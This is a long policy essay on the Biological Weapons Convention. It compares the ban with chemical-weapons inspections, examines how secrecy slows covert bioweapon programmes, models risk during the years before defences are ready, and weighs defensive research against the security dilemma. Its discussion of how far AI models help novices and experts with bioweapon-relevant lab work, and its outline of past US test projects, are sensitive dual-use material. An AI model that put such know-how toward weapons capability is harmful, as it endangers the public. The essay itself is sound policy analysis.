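The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of the verification measures that the BWC lacks. Its agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has several hundred staff and inspects both military sites and chemical factories. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. There is no comparable record for the BWC, because nobody ever counted what its parties had.

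Some members broke the chemical treaty anyway. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under international supervision, but went on using chlorine and later the nerve agent sarin. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, and the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury followed less than six months later.

In both cases the inspectors had checked what the government chose to declare. The treaty also allows a stronger measure, the challenge inspection, in which any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop one. Yet in more than 25 years, no member has asked for one. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused, and it might provoke a demand for a search in return. Adding inspectors to the BWC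 would not be enough if governments were afraid to request inspections.

Chemical weapons inspectors have made lying harder. They identified the poison used in Salisbury and found traces of undeclared chemicals in Syria. After Russia ended the UN inquiry into who was responsible for the Syrian attacks, OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the OPCW name those responsible. Russia opposed this but had no veto. The OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights. That was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons, so the inspectors seem to have raised the chance of being caught (*p*) more than the loss a state suffers if it is caught (*L*).

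BWC inspectors would probably do worse than the OPCW at first, because chemicals are easier to count than biological agents and the OPCW has had decades of practice. But even an imperfect inspectorate can be useful. The OPCW supervised the destruction of enormous arsenals and established facts about violations that the violators had denied.

### An accusation that nobody could settle

Russia's complaint about Ukraine shows what happens without such a body. In 2022 Russia claimed that Ukrainian laboratories with American funding were doing weapons work. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories studied and monitored disease. Many of Russia's documents described dangerous organisms, which public health laboratories also have to handle, so the dispute was about the purpose of the work.

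Russia began by using Article V to call a meeting of the parties in Geneva in August and September 2022. Ukraine and the United States answered its questions, but the parties could not agree on a conclusion. The only earlier meeting of this kind, in 1997, dealt with Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest from an aircraft. Other governments examined the documents but did not settle the matter.

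When Russia then took the complaint to the Security Council, most members abstained. Abstaining was reasonable, because the evidence was weak and Russia's proposed commission was badly designed, but it meant that nobody independent examined the laboratories. The UN Secretary-General could not send a team either, because his power to investigate covers only alleged attacks and Russia's complaint was about research.

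An inspectorate that both sides had accepted beforehand could have picked its own experts, visited the sites and published its findings. The war would have made visits dangerous, and Russia might have rejected findings it did not like. But the ten countries that abstained would have had better evidence than the two sides' claims.

It would also need protection against malicious complaints, because each one could tie up inspectors and give a rival's enemies access to its laboratories. One model is the chemical treaty's rule that a large majority can stop an abusive request. Under the BWC, an accuser can make headlines with almost no proof and faces almost no consequences for being wrong, while an innocent government has no recognised way to clear its name. At the August 2026 session, Russia was still pressing other countries to consider its proposal on declaring military laboratories abroad.

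## How much time a ban buys, and whether governments use it

A ban can slow a weapons programme even if nobody ever detects it. A government that breaks the BWC has to hide the work from foreign spies, and usually from most of its own scientists, and science done in secret tends to go badly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest case for this in her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. According to the extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she found that past programmes had much more trouble acquiring expertise than materials or equipment.

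Much of that expertise is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Some of it belongs to a team rather than any one member, so it disappears when the team breaks up. Scientists pass it on by working side by side for months and talking freely about what went wrong. She argued in an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), that covert programmes suffer most from this problem because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge.

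### How secrecy slows the work

Managers of a covert programme split the work among separate groups and tell each one as little as possible. A scientist with a problem may not know that someone at another site has solved it, or even who else is in the programme. Soviet officials avoided links between sites, which caused serious trouble when work moved from research to production.

Secrecy also limits recruitment, because managers need people who won't defect and often choose loyalty over skill. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a dentist who ran one of South Africa's facilities because the head of the programme trusted him. Unqualified managers may then increase secrecy to hide their failures. In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, where failure could bring harsh punishment, some staff faked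 their results.

Weapons work takes years to learn, even for skilled scientists. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed Vector, a new institute in Siberia, with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn it even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a similar delay at the Stepnogorsk plant. Its staff had detailed instructions for making an anthrax weapon but couldn't make it until some of the designers came to help, and then it took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, within a single well-funded programme. A smaller country might have no experienced weapons scientists to teach its staff.

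She thinks inspections would add to the delay even if they found nothing. Staff who expect a visit stop work, move equipment and hide or destroy their notes, and some of their knowledge is lost. She accepts that the protocol rejected in 2001 would not have caught a violator in the act, but thinks the interruptions alone would have justified it.

### How much of the delay comes from the ban

Programmes can be slow without a ban. The American programme was legal, but in 27 years it never produced a weapon that satisfied the military. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly blames the dozen or so agencies that shared decisions about it. She also points out that by the 1960s the Soviet Union had achieved only about as much as the United States, despite starting some 20 years earlier. The BWC did not yet exist, so it can't explain the Soviet programme's inefficiency in those years.

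Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and she replied. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asked how such a badly organised Soviet programme had achieved anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists escape interference from Moscow, whereas the few people in Iraq's programme could not escape interference from Saddam Hussein. She answered that the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every Soviet facility. She added that Wouter Basson, who ran South Africa's programme, had almost complete freedom and used it to enrich himself.

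Hymans also observed that South Africa's programme achieved its leaders' main aim of supplying poisons for assassinations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls it a failure because she counts only weapons that can cause mass casualties. Both descriptions are fair, and together they suggest that secrecy hinders work on mass-casualty weapons much more than work on assassination poisons. A ban probably does little to delay a security service that wants to poison a few people.

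The podcast's host pointed out that the governments and groups willing to break the taboo have often been dictatorships or cults, which might run any scientific project badly. If so, poor management caused some of the delay that seems to come from secrecy, and a well-managed violator could move faster than Iraq did.

The ban therefore does add delay, but nobody has measured how much. Several years seems plausible for a middle-sized state. A delay that long can also prevent a state from ever getting an effective weapon, because a slow programme may not outlast the government that wants it. The Iraqi and South African programmes both ended before they had produced an effective mass-casualty weapon.

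Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wondered whether it might be better to let such governments waste their money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed, because a government left alone might get the years of stable work it needs. If she is right, other countries have to keep up the pressure for the delay to last.

### The window of vulnerability

Until good defences exist, the world is in a window of vulnerability. A simple model shows how a ban and better defences combine to make that window less dangerous. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which dangerous programmes arise, meaning programmes whose weapons today's defences couldn't handle. For small values, *h* is roughly the chance of one arising in any given year. Let *T* be the number of years until defences are ready. If *h* stays constant and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance that a dangerous programme comes first is

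*P* = 1 − e^(−*hT*)

where e is about 2.718. The values below are invented, to show how the model behaves.

| Yearly rate at the start | Years until defences are ready | Chance a programme comes first, if the rate stays constant | The same, if the rate grows about 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 15 | 59% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 15 | 26% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 5 | 26% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 10% | 12% |

Suppose the yearly hazard *h* is 0.06 without a ban and 0.02 with one. Over 15 years, the ban cuts the risk from 59% to 26%. Without a ban, getting defences ready in five years instead of 15 also cuts the risk to 26%, because the risk depends only on *h* multiplied by *T*, the years until defences are ready. Doing both cuts it to about 10%, so a government that has one still gains a lot from the other.

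If defences are never developed, *P* approaches 100% for any rate above zero, and the ban only postpones the danger. The delay could still be long, since the average wait for a dangerous programme is 1/*h* years, or about 17 years at a rate of 0.06 and 50 years at 0.02.

The assumption of a constant rate is the easiest to doubt, since better technology should make programmes easier. If the rate starts at *h*₀ and grows at a rate *g*, the exponent *hT* becomes *h*₀(e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. The last column of the table uses *g* = 0.1. When the rate grows, shortening the wait reduces the chance more than cutting the initial rate by the same proportion, because it avoids the later and more dangerous years. Starting from 88%, cutting the initial rate by two-thirds brings the chance down to 50%, while cutting the wait by two-thirds brings it down to 32%.

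Nobody knows the value of *h*. If only the American and Soviet programmes count as dangerous, there were two in the century that Carus surveyed, a rate of 0.02 a year. But two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and both programmes began before the BWC.

In this model, a ban that only delays programmes lowers *h* only temporarily if governments start programmes at a steady rate. Suppose every programme eventually succeeds and secrecy adds five years to each. The first weapons arrive five years later, but after that they arrive as often as they would have without the ban. The BWC has been in force for more than 50 years, so the world has already had that one-off delay. To lower *h* permanently, a ban has to stop some programmes from starting or finishing, unless the starting rate is rising. If that rate grows by 10% a year, a permanent five-year lag would keep *h* about 40% lower than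 it would otherwise be.

Other simplifications matter too. Defences become ready at different times, and partial protection is worth having. Some governments have built these weapons and never used them, so a programme doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. The values of *h* and *T* can also affect each other. Good defences make a programme less attractive, which lowers *h*, while a ban that made governments complacent would lengthen *T*.

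### Does AI shorten the delay for states?

AI could raise *h* by supplying some of the expertise that covert programmes lack. But most of the research has tested novices, and governments already have trained biologists.

The most realistic test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, people with little biology experience attempted five tasks that modelled part of producing a virus, using a harmless agent. Half could use AI chatbots and half had only the internet. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that of the 153 participants, four with AI and five without completed the core tasks. The chatbots often gave plausible but wrong answers, and both groups found YouTube more useful.

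AI helps novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between the two studies fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may already be out of date, because developers released four stronger models in the six months Active Site took to publish.

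Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They say AI models can put into words much of what a technical project needs, and cite a Norwegian extremist who made a complex explosive without formal training. The example is a fair warning about amateurs, but it is weaker evidence about biology because chemicals, unlike organisms, don't mutate or die.

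The evidence on skilled people is more relevant to states. On a test of 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong, leading experts averaged 22%, while the latest AI models scored between 55% and 61%. The AI company Anthropic found that its models helped biologists with PhDs work much faster and write better experimental plans, although every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026) that AI most helps people who have real skills but can't yet do everything themselves. Wiblin, the host, added that for the hardest projects, a state programme might be the only group close enough to success for AI to make the difference.

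Experts who met to discuss the subject were similarly divided about where the danger lies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Some worried that chatbots would spread knowledge to more people, and others that specialised biological tools could let sophisticated groups do things nobody can do now. Only the specialised tools would make much difference to a government with its own institutes.

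Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own categories give a reason to worry about smaller states. She describes most of the scientists in the Iraqi and South African programmes as "sub-experts", people with advanced training but no experience of weapons work. These sub-experts resemble the middle group that Moulange thinks AI helps most. A covert programme struggles because its staff can't ask outsiders for advice, and an AI model could give some of that advice without being a security risk. Asking an American company's chatbot might attract attention, but a government can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Most specialised biological tools are also freely available already.

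AI would not remove every obstacle that secrecy creates. Staff would still need practice, and no study has tested whether AI helps with sustained production. Frightened scientists could still fake results. AI could even make bad management worse. Anthropic's evaluators found that the company's models sometimes encouraged experts to pursue unworkable ideas, and such ideas could go unchallenged in a programme where nobody dares to contradict the boss.

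Cheaper biotechnology probably matters less to states than to small groups, because lack of money has seldom held states back. It might help states hide their programmes, if smaller laboratories can do work that once needed a large plant. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical of such predictions, since new tools usually bring new problems that take skill to solve. She would worry more about technology that made living agents predictable or let scientists switch easily from one agent to another.

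In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research can also have peaceful aims, so these cases don't show how many weapons programmes use AI. The following month the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that British government testers had found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling with a complete design task.

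AI has therefore probably shortened the delay for states, by more than the trial with novices suggests but less than the test scores do. It will be hard to be more precise, partly because making parts of a weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the BWC. When a Microsoft team tested whether companies that sell synthetic DNA could spot dangerous orders, it kept its designs on the computer after a warning that making them might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

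AI can also shorten *T* by helping scientists detect outbreaks and design vaccines. If it doubled *h* and halved *T*, the two effects would cancel out in the model. But a new vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it, and AI can speed up those steps much less than it can speed up design.

### What governments did with the time

Governments could have started building defences in earnest in 1975, when the BWC entered into force. The United States seems to have been slow to do so. Two decades later, President Clinton was still proposing better disease surveillance and stockpiles of vaccines.

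After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent more than $60 billion on biodefence by 2014, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. That is over 70% more than the $35 billion she estimates the Soviet Union spent on its bioweapons programme in 60 years, though the comparison does not adjust for inflation.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the United States got little for its spending on biodefence. After a decade, BioShield, a programme meant to produce medical countermeasures, had not delivered a new vaccine. BioWatch, a network of sensors in major cities, kept raising false alarms, and its results could take days because staff had to collect filters by hand and take them to a laboratory. Most of the effort was also aimed at terrorists, whom she considers much less capable than states. Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation* summarises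 an article in which she argues that the spending did more to persuade others to seek bioweapons than to dissuade them. One reason is that an enemy can see from well-publicised failures that the country is still vulnerable.

COVID-19 then tested these preparations. The US government's emergency stockpile didn't hold enough masks even for essential workers, as Snyder-Beattie acknowledged in a correction to his interview with 80,000 Hours. Vaccine development went much better. Scientists designed vaccines based on mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, soon after they had the virus's genetic sequence. Testing them on tens of thousands of people took much longer, but the pandemic showed that a government can shorten *T* by spending heavily and working closely with industry.

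In August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million in mRNA research funding. Coller (2026) argues in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon* that this broke up a research system that military funding can't replace, because the government is almost the only customer for such vaccines and companies follow its lead. He wants Congress to restore the money and the Pentagon to build its own manufacturing capacity. By his figures, 46% of the mRNA vaccines in clinical development come from China.

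Jeff Coller, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, co-founded a company and a trade group in this field, and he discloses his commercial stake. He also overstates some of his case, writing that adversaries can design and deploy engineered threats in weeks when even rich programmes have needed years. His point about lost capacity doesn't depend on that claim. The sum was small beside the $60 billion, but research teams that took years to build are hard to reassemble, for the same reasons that weapons teams are.

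International preparations have moved slowly too. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement, meant to prevent a repeat of the disjointed response to COVID-19. To get it approved, they left out the rules for its main bargain, under which countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. They planned to finish those rules by May 2026. BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reports that a seventh round of talks ended in July with rich and developing countries still disagreeing, and that governments can't begin to ratify the agreement until the rules are complete.

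### Does a ban breed complacency?

A ban could delay defences if it persuaded governments that they no longer needed them. In the model, the delay would have to be long to cancel out the benefit of a strong ban. A ban that cut *h* from 0.06 to 0.02 would leave the danger unchanged only if it also tripled the wait for defences, from 15 years to 45. A weaker ban that cut *h* only to 0.05 would lose its benefit if the wait grew by three years.

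The history of spending doesn't suggest that the treaty is the main cause of neglect. The BWC was in force during the slow years before 2001, the boom that followed and the cuts of 2025. American spending rose after an attack, and vaccines again drew a surge of money and attention during a pandemic. In both cases, fear seems to explain the effort better than anything that happened to the treaty, and interest faded as the fear did.

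Governments evidently don't need a treaty to become complacent about disease. No ban could have made them feel protected from natural pandemics, yet they neglected masks and are still arguing over how to share vaccines.

The BWC may still have affected what governments prepared for. After 2001 the United States prepared mainly for terrorists, although it had learned only a decade earlier how large the Soviet programme was. Perhaps officials assumed that the ban had dealt with states, but they may have been reacting to the latest attack. Budget papers from the 1970s and 1980s would be better evidence. If they showed officials citing the treaty as a reason to cut vaccines, protective equipment or research, the charge that it made governments complacent would be much stronger.

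## Does defensive research weaken the ban?

When a government uses the time a ban provides to prepare defences, its research can look from outside like the start of a weapons programme. To test a vaccine, its scientists need the disease agent, and sometimes a version with changes an enemy might have made. A nervous rival may begin similar work, which alarms the first government, and both end up less safe although neither meant to attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), a law article on the BWC, predicts that such dilemmas will be more acute with dual-use technology.

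If the dilemma is strong enough, even a fairly small rise in other governments' suspicion could cancel the benefit of getting defences ready sooner. In the model of the window of vulnerability, the danger depends on *h*, the yearly rate at which dangerous programmes arise, multiplied by *T*, the years until defences are ready. To use invented numbers, suppose research on dangerous agents cuts *T* from 15 years to 12, but also frightens other governments enough to raise *h* from 0.02 to 0.025. The product is 0.3 both before and after, so the research has not reduced the danger.

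When biological weapons were legal, defensive research easily led to offensive programmes. The same law article quotes American planners who concluded in 1942 that "the best defense is offense and the threat of offense". The BWC bans offensive programmes, so the dispute now is about how close a government's defensive research may come to one.

### The projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001, *New York Times* journalists revealed three secret American projects. Christian Enemark notes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) that these journalists appear to be the only public source on the projects.

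- In Project Clear Vision (1997–2000), a CIA contractor built and tested a small bomb of Soviet design, filled with harmless bacteria.
- In Project Bacchus (1999–2000), a Defense Department agency built a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It also produced only harmless bacteria.
- In Project Jefferson (2001), the Defense Intelligence Agency set out to reproduce an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

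The Bush administration said all three were lawful because their purpose was defensive. This argument is strongest for Jefferson, because an agent's legality under Article I depends on its purpose, and testing a vaccine against an existing strain is a protective purpose. Russia had also refused to share the strain.

Clear Vision is much harder to justify. The second part of Article I bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and makes no exception for protective work. Enemark compares the bomb to a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, said the drafters never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, because a country could then build every part of a weapon and call it protection.

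Officials in Washington had argued about this before the tests. Leonard's reading is more convincing, because otherwise the second part of Article I would add very little to the first. A defender of the project could still say that nobody designed a test copy for hostile use, and American law, unlike the treaty, expressly permits delivery systems for protective purposes. The BWC has no court or inspectorate to settle the matter.

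The secrecy probably did more damage than the experiments. The United States had left all three projects out of its yearly declarations, which it had presented as a model for other countries. Jonathan Tucker of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that the administration seemed to imply that the declarations covered only Defense Department work. That could excuse leaving out the CIA's project but not the other two. Tucker thought the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret.

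He also reports that the United States rejected the inspection protocol in 2001 partly to protect classified research of this kind. This is the clearest case of defensive research weakening the ban, and the effect didn't depend on rivals fearing the research.

### Tucker's warning

After the anthrax letters of 2001, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million a year to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Enemark considers most of this work clearly benign. Tucker criticised what officials called science-based threat assessment, in which laboratories made and studied offensive agents so that others could design defences against them.

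The government wanted to shorten the time between discovering a new threat and having a drug or vaccine for it. Tucker thought the government was overestimating terrorists' skills. He also doubted that American scientists could guess what an enemy would make, because people tend to assume an adversary would solve a problem the way they would. If the scientists guess wrong, they have created a new danger and a defence against something nobody else was planning to make.

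Tucker's larger worry was the "biological security dilemma", an idea he credits to the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Because a rival's intentions are hard to read, governments react to what it can do. Other governments might copy the American research for defensive reasons, and their programmes could later become offensive.

Colonel Gerald Parker, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, said his department would not make organisms more dangerous for "what-if" studies, but might have to test a threat if reliable information showed that somebody else had already created it. This limit is sensible and would probably allow Project Jefferson. Tucker replied that other countries might still see the work as cover for an offensive programme, because defensive and offensive research differ largely in intent.

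American officials had once interpreted the BWC more strictly. In 1989 the commander of the Army's main biodefence laboratory told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make organisms more virulent or easier to spread. By 2004 a new biodefence centre at Fort Detrick was planning studies in those areas. The following year the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, citing Chinese military research on how germs behave in the air. Enemark saw a double standard, since the new American centre planned to study the same subject. Chinese analysts could reasonably be as suspicious of that work as American analysts were of China's.

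### Has defensive research made anyone arm?

David Malet and Herman Rogers went further than Tucker in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas* (2010), arguing that American biodefence after 2001 could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by pushing rivals to arm, spreading dangerous samples among poorly supervised contractors and letting material leak from government laboratories.

Their evidence for leaks is strong. Tucker had warned that trusted insiders were a greater risk than burglars, and the FBI later named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at Fort Detrick, as the sole sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. If the FBI was right, a defensive programme supplied the spores and the skill for an attack that was then used to justify a much larger defensive programme. But the case shows a danger from individuals, and it isn't evidence that any government armed in response to defensive research.

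Malet and Rogers offer mostly reasoning on that point. Neither they nor Tucker identify a state that started a weapons programme because of American biodefence after 2001. Poor Toulabi's data include no new biological programmes from 1986 to 2010, although American spending grew fastest in the last decade of that period. A secret programme could be missing from the data, and American research may have helped supporters of an existing programme, in Russia for example, to keep their budgets. Still, the arms race these critics feared has not visibly happened.

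Older cases give more reason for concern. The United States started its biological weapons programme partly because it mistakenly feared a German one, and many Soviet officials never believed that Nixon had ended the American programme. In both cases the suspicious government had little reliable information about the other side, so secrecy matters at least as much as the research itself.

### Which defences look threatening

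A defensive measure should worry a rival only to the extent that states with weapons programmes are more likely to adopt it than states without them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour has a weapons programme. If states with and without programmes are equally likely to place a large order for hospital masks, such an order should leave the estimate at 10%. If states with programmes are three times as likely as those without to make altered disease agents in secret, discovering such work should raise the estimate to 25%.

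Altered agents are also worrying because they give the neighbour's scientists samples and experience that a later, more aggressive government could use.

| Defence | Offensive skill it builds | Why a rival might worry anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, respirators and air cleaning | None | An attacker would want to protect its own side |
| Disease surveillance | Very little | Laboratories collect dangerous samples, sometimes with foreign military funding |
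| Vaccine factories | Some, if they grow organisms in bulk | The Soviet Union hid weapons work behind similar plants |
| Vaccinating troops against one agent | None in itself | The army may be planning to use that agent |
| Reproducing a rival's altered agent | A lot | The same samples could go into a weapon |
| Inventing agents or building delivery devices | The most | The work is nearly the same as developing a weapon |

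Some biological defences can be developed without offensive weapons, so Malet and Rogers go too far when they write that adequate defences require someone to create and test such weapons first. A respirator filters particles whatever they contain, and its designers don't need a dangerous organism to test it. The American government recognised this early. In December 1975 the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, issued guidelines on what the BWC allowed, and Tucker quotes their examples: protective masks and clothing, air and water filters, detectors and decontamination systems. The guidelines also allowed "vulnerability studies", but did not mention creating new agents or ways of delivering them.

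Vaccinating soldiers is harder to classify. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American forces captured some Iraqi soldiers whose blood contained antibodies against anthrax. Enemark writes that this was reportedly one reason the US military began to fear an Iraqi anthrax attack. The fear was reasonable, since an army that plans to spread a disease has to protect its own troops, and Iraq did turn out to have anthrax weapons. But an army that expects an anthrax attack would vaccinate too, as the United States did with many of its soldiers for the same war. Antibodies can also come from natural infection, because people can catch anthrax from livestock.

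The circumstances can make vaccination more or less alarming. A secret campaign against a single rare disease, shortly before a war, deserves more suspicion than an announced one that also covers health workers. Offering the vaccine to neighbouring countries would be even more reassuring, because it would remove much of the advantage an attacker gains by protecting only its own side.

### The charges against American laboratories

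Disease surveillance is among the least threatening defences, yet it has drawn the loudest accusations. The Russian news site Life.ru reported that on 20 October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a UN General Assembly committee that Pentagon-supported Ukrainian laboratories may have developed components of biological weapons. China's foreign ministry had raised the subject in March 2022, calling on the United States to account for its military biological work at home and abroad and to accept international verification.

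Ukraine and the United States reply that the laboratories monitor disease. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* says independent investigators have debunked the Russian claims. American officials have sometimes weakened their own case. In June 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence released material about foreign laboratories, and *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026), a fact-check for an Irish news site, described her claims as misinformation.

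How much openness can help depends partly on whether the accusers believe their own charges. In a real security dilemma, each side fears the other, and better information can reduce that fear. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, regards the Russian charges as a deliberate campaign that has run for more than a decade. If she is right, openness will not satisfy the Russian government, though it could still persuade undecided countries. Some Chinese and Russian officials may also be sincerely suspicious, particularly of secret research funded by the Pentagon.

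### Must denial and dissuasion compete?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's essay presents two policies as rivals. Deterrence by denial means trying to convince an enemy that strong defences would make an attack fail. Dissuasion means trying to convince a government not to start a programme, by showing that the weapons are difficult, expensive and unreliable. Parthemore and Weber (2021) argue for denial in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, responding to fears that American failures during COVID-19 had encouraged hostile governments.

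Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that denial assumes the weapons are easy to make, and that repeating this could attract new interest in them. She also thinks the defences aren't good enough to deter anyone. She found surveillance, the health system and public cooperation lacking during COVID-19, and says the defences would also need coordination between levels of government and drug companies that can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar agent. Unlike a missile shield, which a defence ministry can run largely by itself, these defences depend on people agreeing to be vaccinated.

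Her example is the slow American response to bird flu in dairy cows in 2024. Officials said industry could make 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days. At two doses each, that would protect about 62 million people, less than a fifth of the population. Scientists already knew the virus well, so an unfamiliar one would probably be harder to deal with.

Her last objection is the security dilemma. Advocates of denial want the Pentagon to lead the work and to use laboratories it supports abroad. She argues that this would make the work look more military and give Russia more material for its accusations.

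These are good arguments against boasting about weak defences or putting soldiers in charge, but not against having defences. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself calls better detection and response necessary, and wants a civilian health agency to run them for the benefit of the general public.

In the inequality *B* > *C* + *pL*, good defences reduce *B*, what a government expects to gain from the weapons. Dissuasion leads a government to expect a higher *C*, the cost of a secret programme, and a smaller chance of producing a working weapon. Both make a programme less attractive, so a country can pursue defences and dissuasion together. *Defining the palette of biodeterrence*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, similarly argues for combining several kinds of deterrence in one framework.

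The two policies do call for conflicting public messages. It is awkward for officials to ask a parliament for billions to counter a terrible threat while telling foreign governments that biological weapons rarely work. They can avoid this conflict by citing natural pandemics, which justify most of the same spending without advertising biological weapons.

Dissuasion also depends on the weapons staying difficult to make. If AI or better laboratory tools make them easier to produce, governments will eventually notice. Denial through masks and clean air would still work. Relying on difficulty alone would therefore be risky, even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has described the past correctly.

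### Making defensive work easier to trust

Tucker wanted the United States to list every biodefence project in its yearly declarations, including the classified ones, while leaving out details that would help someone make a weapon. Agencies would have to justify secrecy case by case. Openness and security would still conflict, because even a short description can reveal which diseases a country fears it can't treat. But a rival that learns of a project from a declaration has less reason to suspect a weapon than one that learns of it from a newspaper.

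He also proposed joint research with allies, and eventually with Russia if it opened its military laboratories. Foreign scientists working on a project would probably notice an offensive purpose. Cooperation among allies would do less to reassure China or Russia, which might suspect the whole group.

Peer review goes further by inviting outsiders into laboratories. In August 2016 Germany let 20 international experts assess parts of its armed forces' microbiology institute, according to Bertherat and her colleagues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection. In 2018 Georgia invited 19 experts and diplomats to its Lugar Center, a public health laboratory. The German visit is the better model for defensive research, because military laboratories cause the most suspicion. But such visits can't rule out secret work elsewhere.

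Oversight of American biodefence research was weak when Tucker wrote. Each agency judged whether its own research complied with the BWC, and a planned national advisory board had no authority over classified projects. He suggested a board drawn from several departments, with regular reports to the congressional intelligence committees. Masood Khan, the Pakistani diplomat about to preside over the BWC review conference, also said he wanted biodefence research to be open to scientific oversight, in an interview in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006).

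Tucker's boldest proposal was that the president should publicly renounce research that makes organisms more dangerous in order to study possible threats, and ask other countries to do the same. Scientists could still test drugs and vaccines against an altered agent that another country had already made, but only with the president's permission and after a legal review. Enemark thought such a statement could influence other governments as Nixon's did in 1969.

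Keeping the promise would leave a government with somewhat less warning of what an enemy might invent, though Tucker considered those predictions unreliable anyway. A bigger difficulty is that outsiders couldn't check whether the government was keeping it. Tucker's partial answer was to give scientists confidential ways to report violations, legal protection for doing so, and a professional code that required them to report. A government could then hide a violation only if everyone in the laboratory stayed silent.

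## Which defences should come first

If a ban mainly delays state programmes, governments have to prepare for an attack once the delay ends. The attacker will have chosen its weapon in secret, so defences should work against an unidentified agent. The attack will probably come without warning, so defences should be ready beforehand. A state can also strike many places at once, so defences should be able to cover a whole population.

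Much traditional biodefence fails at least one of these tests. After 2001 the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, but that vaccine would not protect against most other diseases. A vaccine designed after an attack would match the agent but arrive late. A good respirator passes all three tests if somebody has bought it before the attack.

People who think the ban works by changing what states want would start with attribution and transparency rather than respirators, and supporters of verification would pay for inspectors. These measures need other governments to cooperate, but a country can buy respirators by itself.

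The proposed BWC meetings on verification would cost only about $600,000 a year, the price of 60,000 respirators at $10 each. Preparedness and treaty work therefore compete for officials' attention much more than for money.

### Respirators

Snyder-Beattie has the most developed "buy time" plan. It has four pillars: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. Masks, clean air and early warning are meant to keep society running until a vaccine or drug ends the emergency. He thinks a crash programme could put all four in place in about two and a half years.

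The plan relies most on the elastomeric respirator, a rubbery mask with replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a good one keeps out 99% of particles, a protection factor of 100. Some models also filter the air the wearer breathes out, so if two people wear them, the particles passing between them fall by a factor of 10,000. The filters last about six months in use, and tests suggest the mask keeps for 20 years in storage. He says it fits 90% of faces without training.

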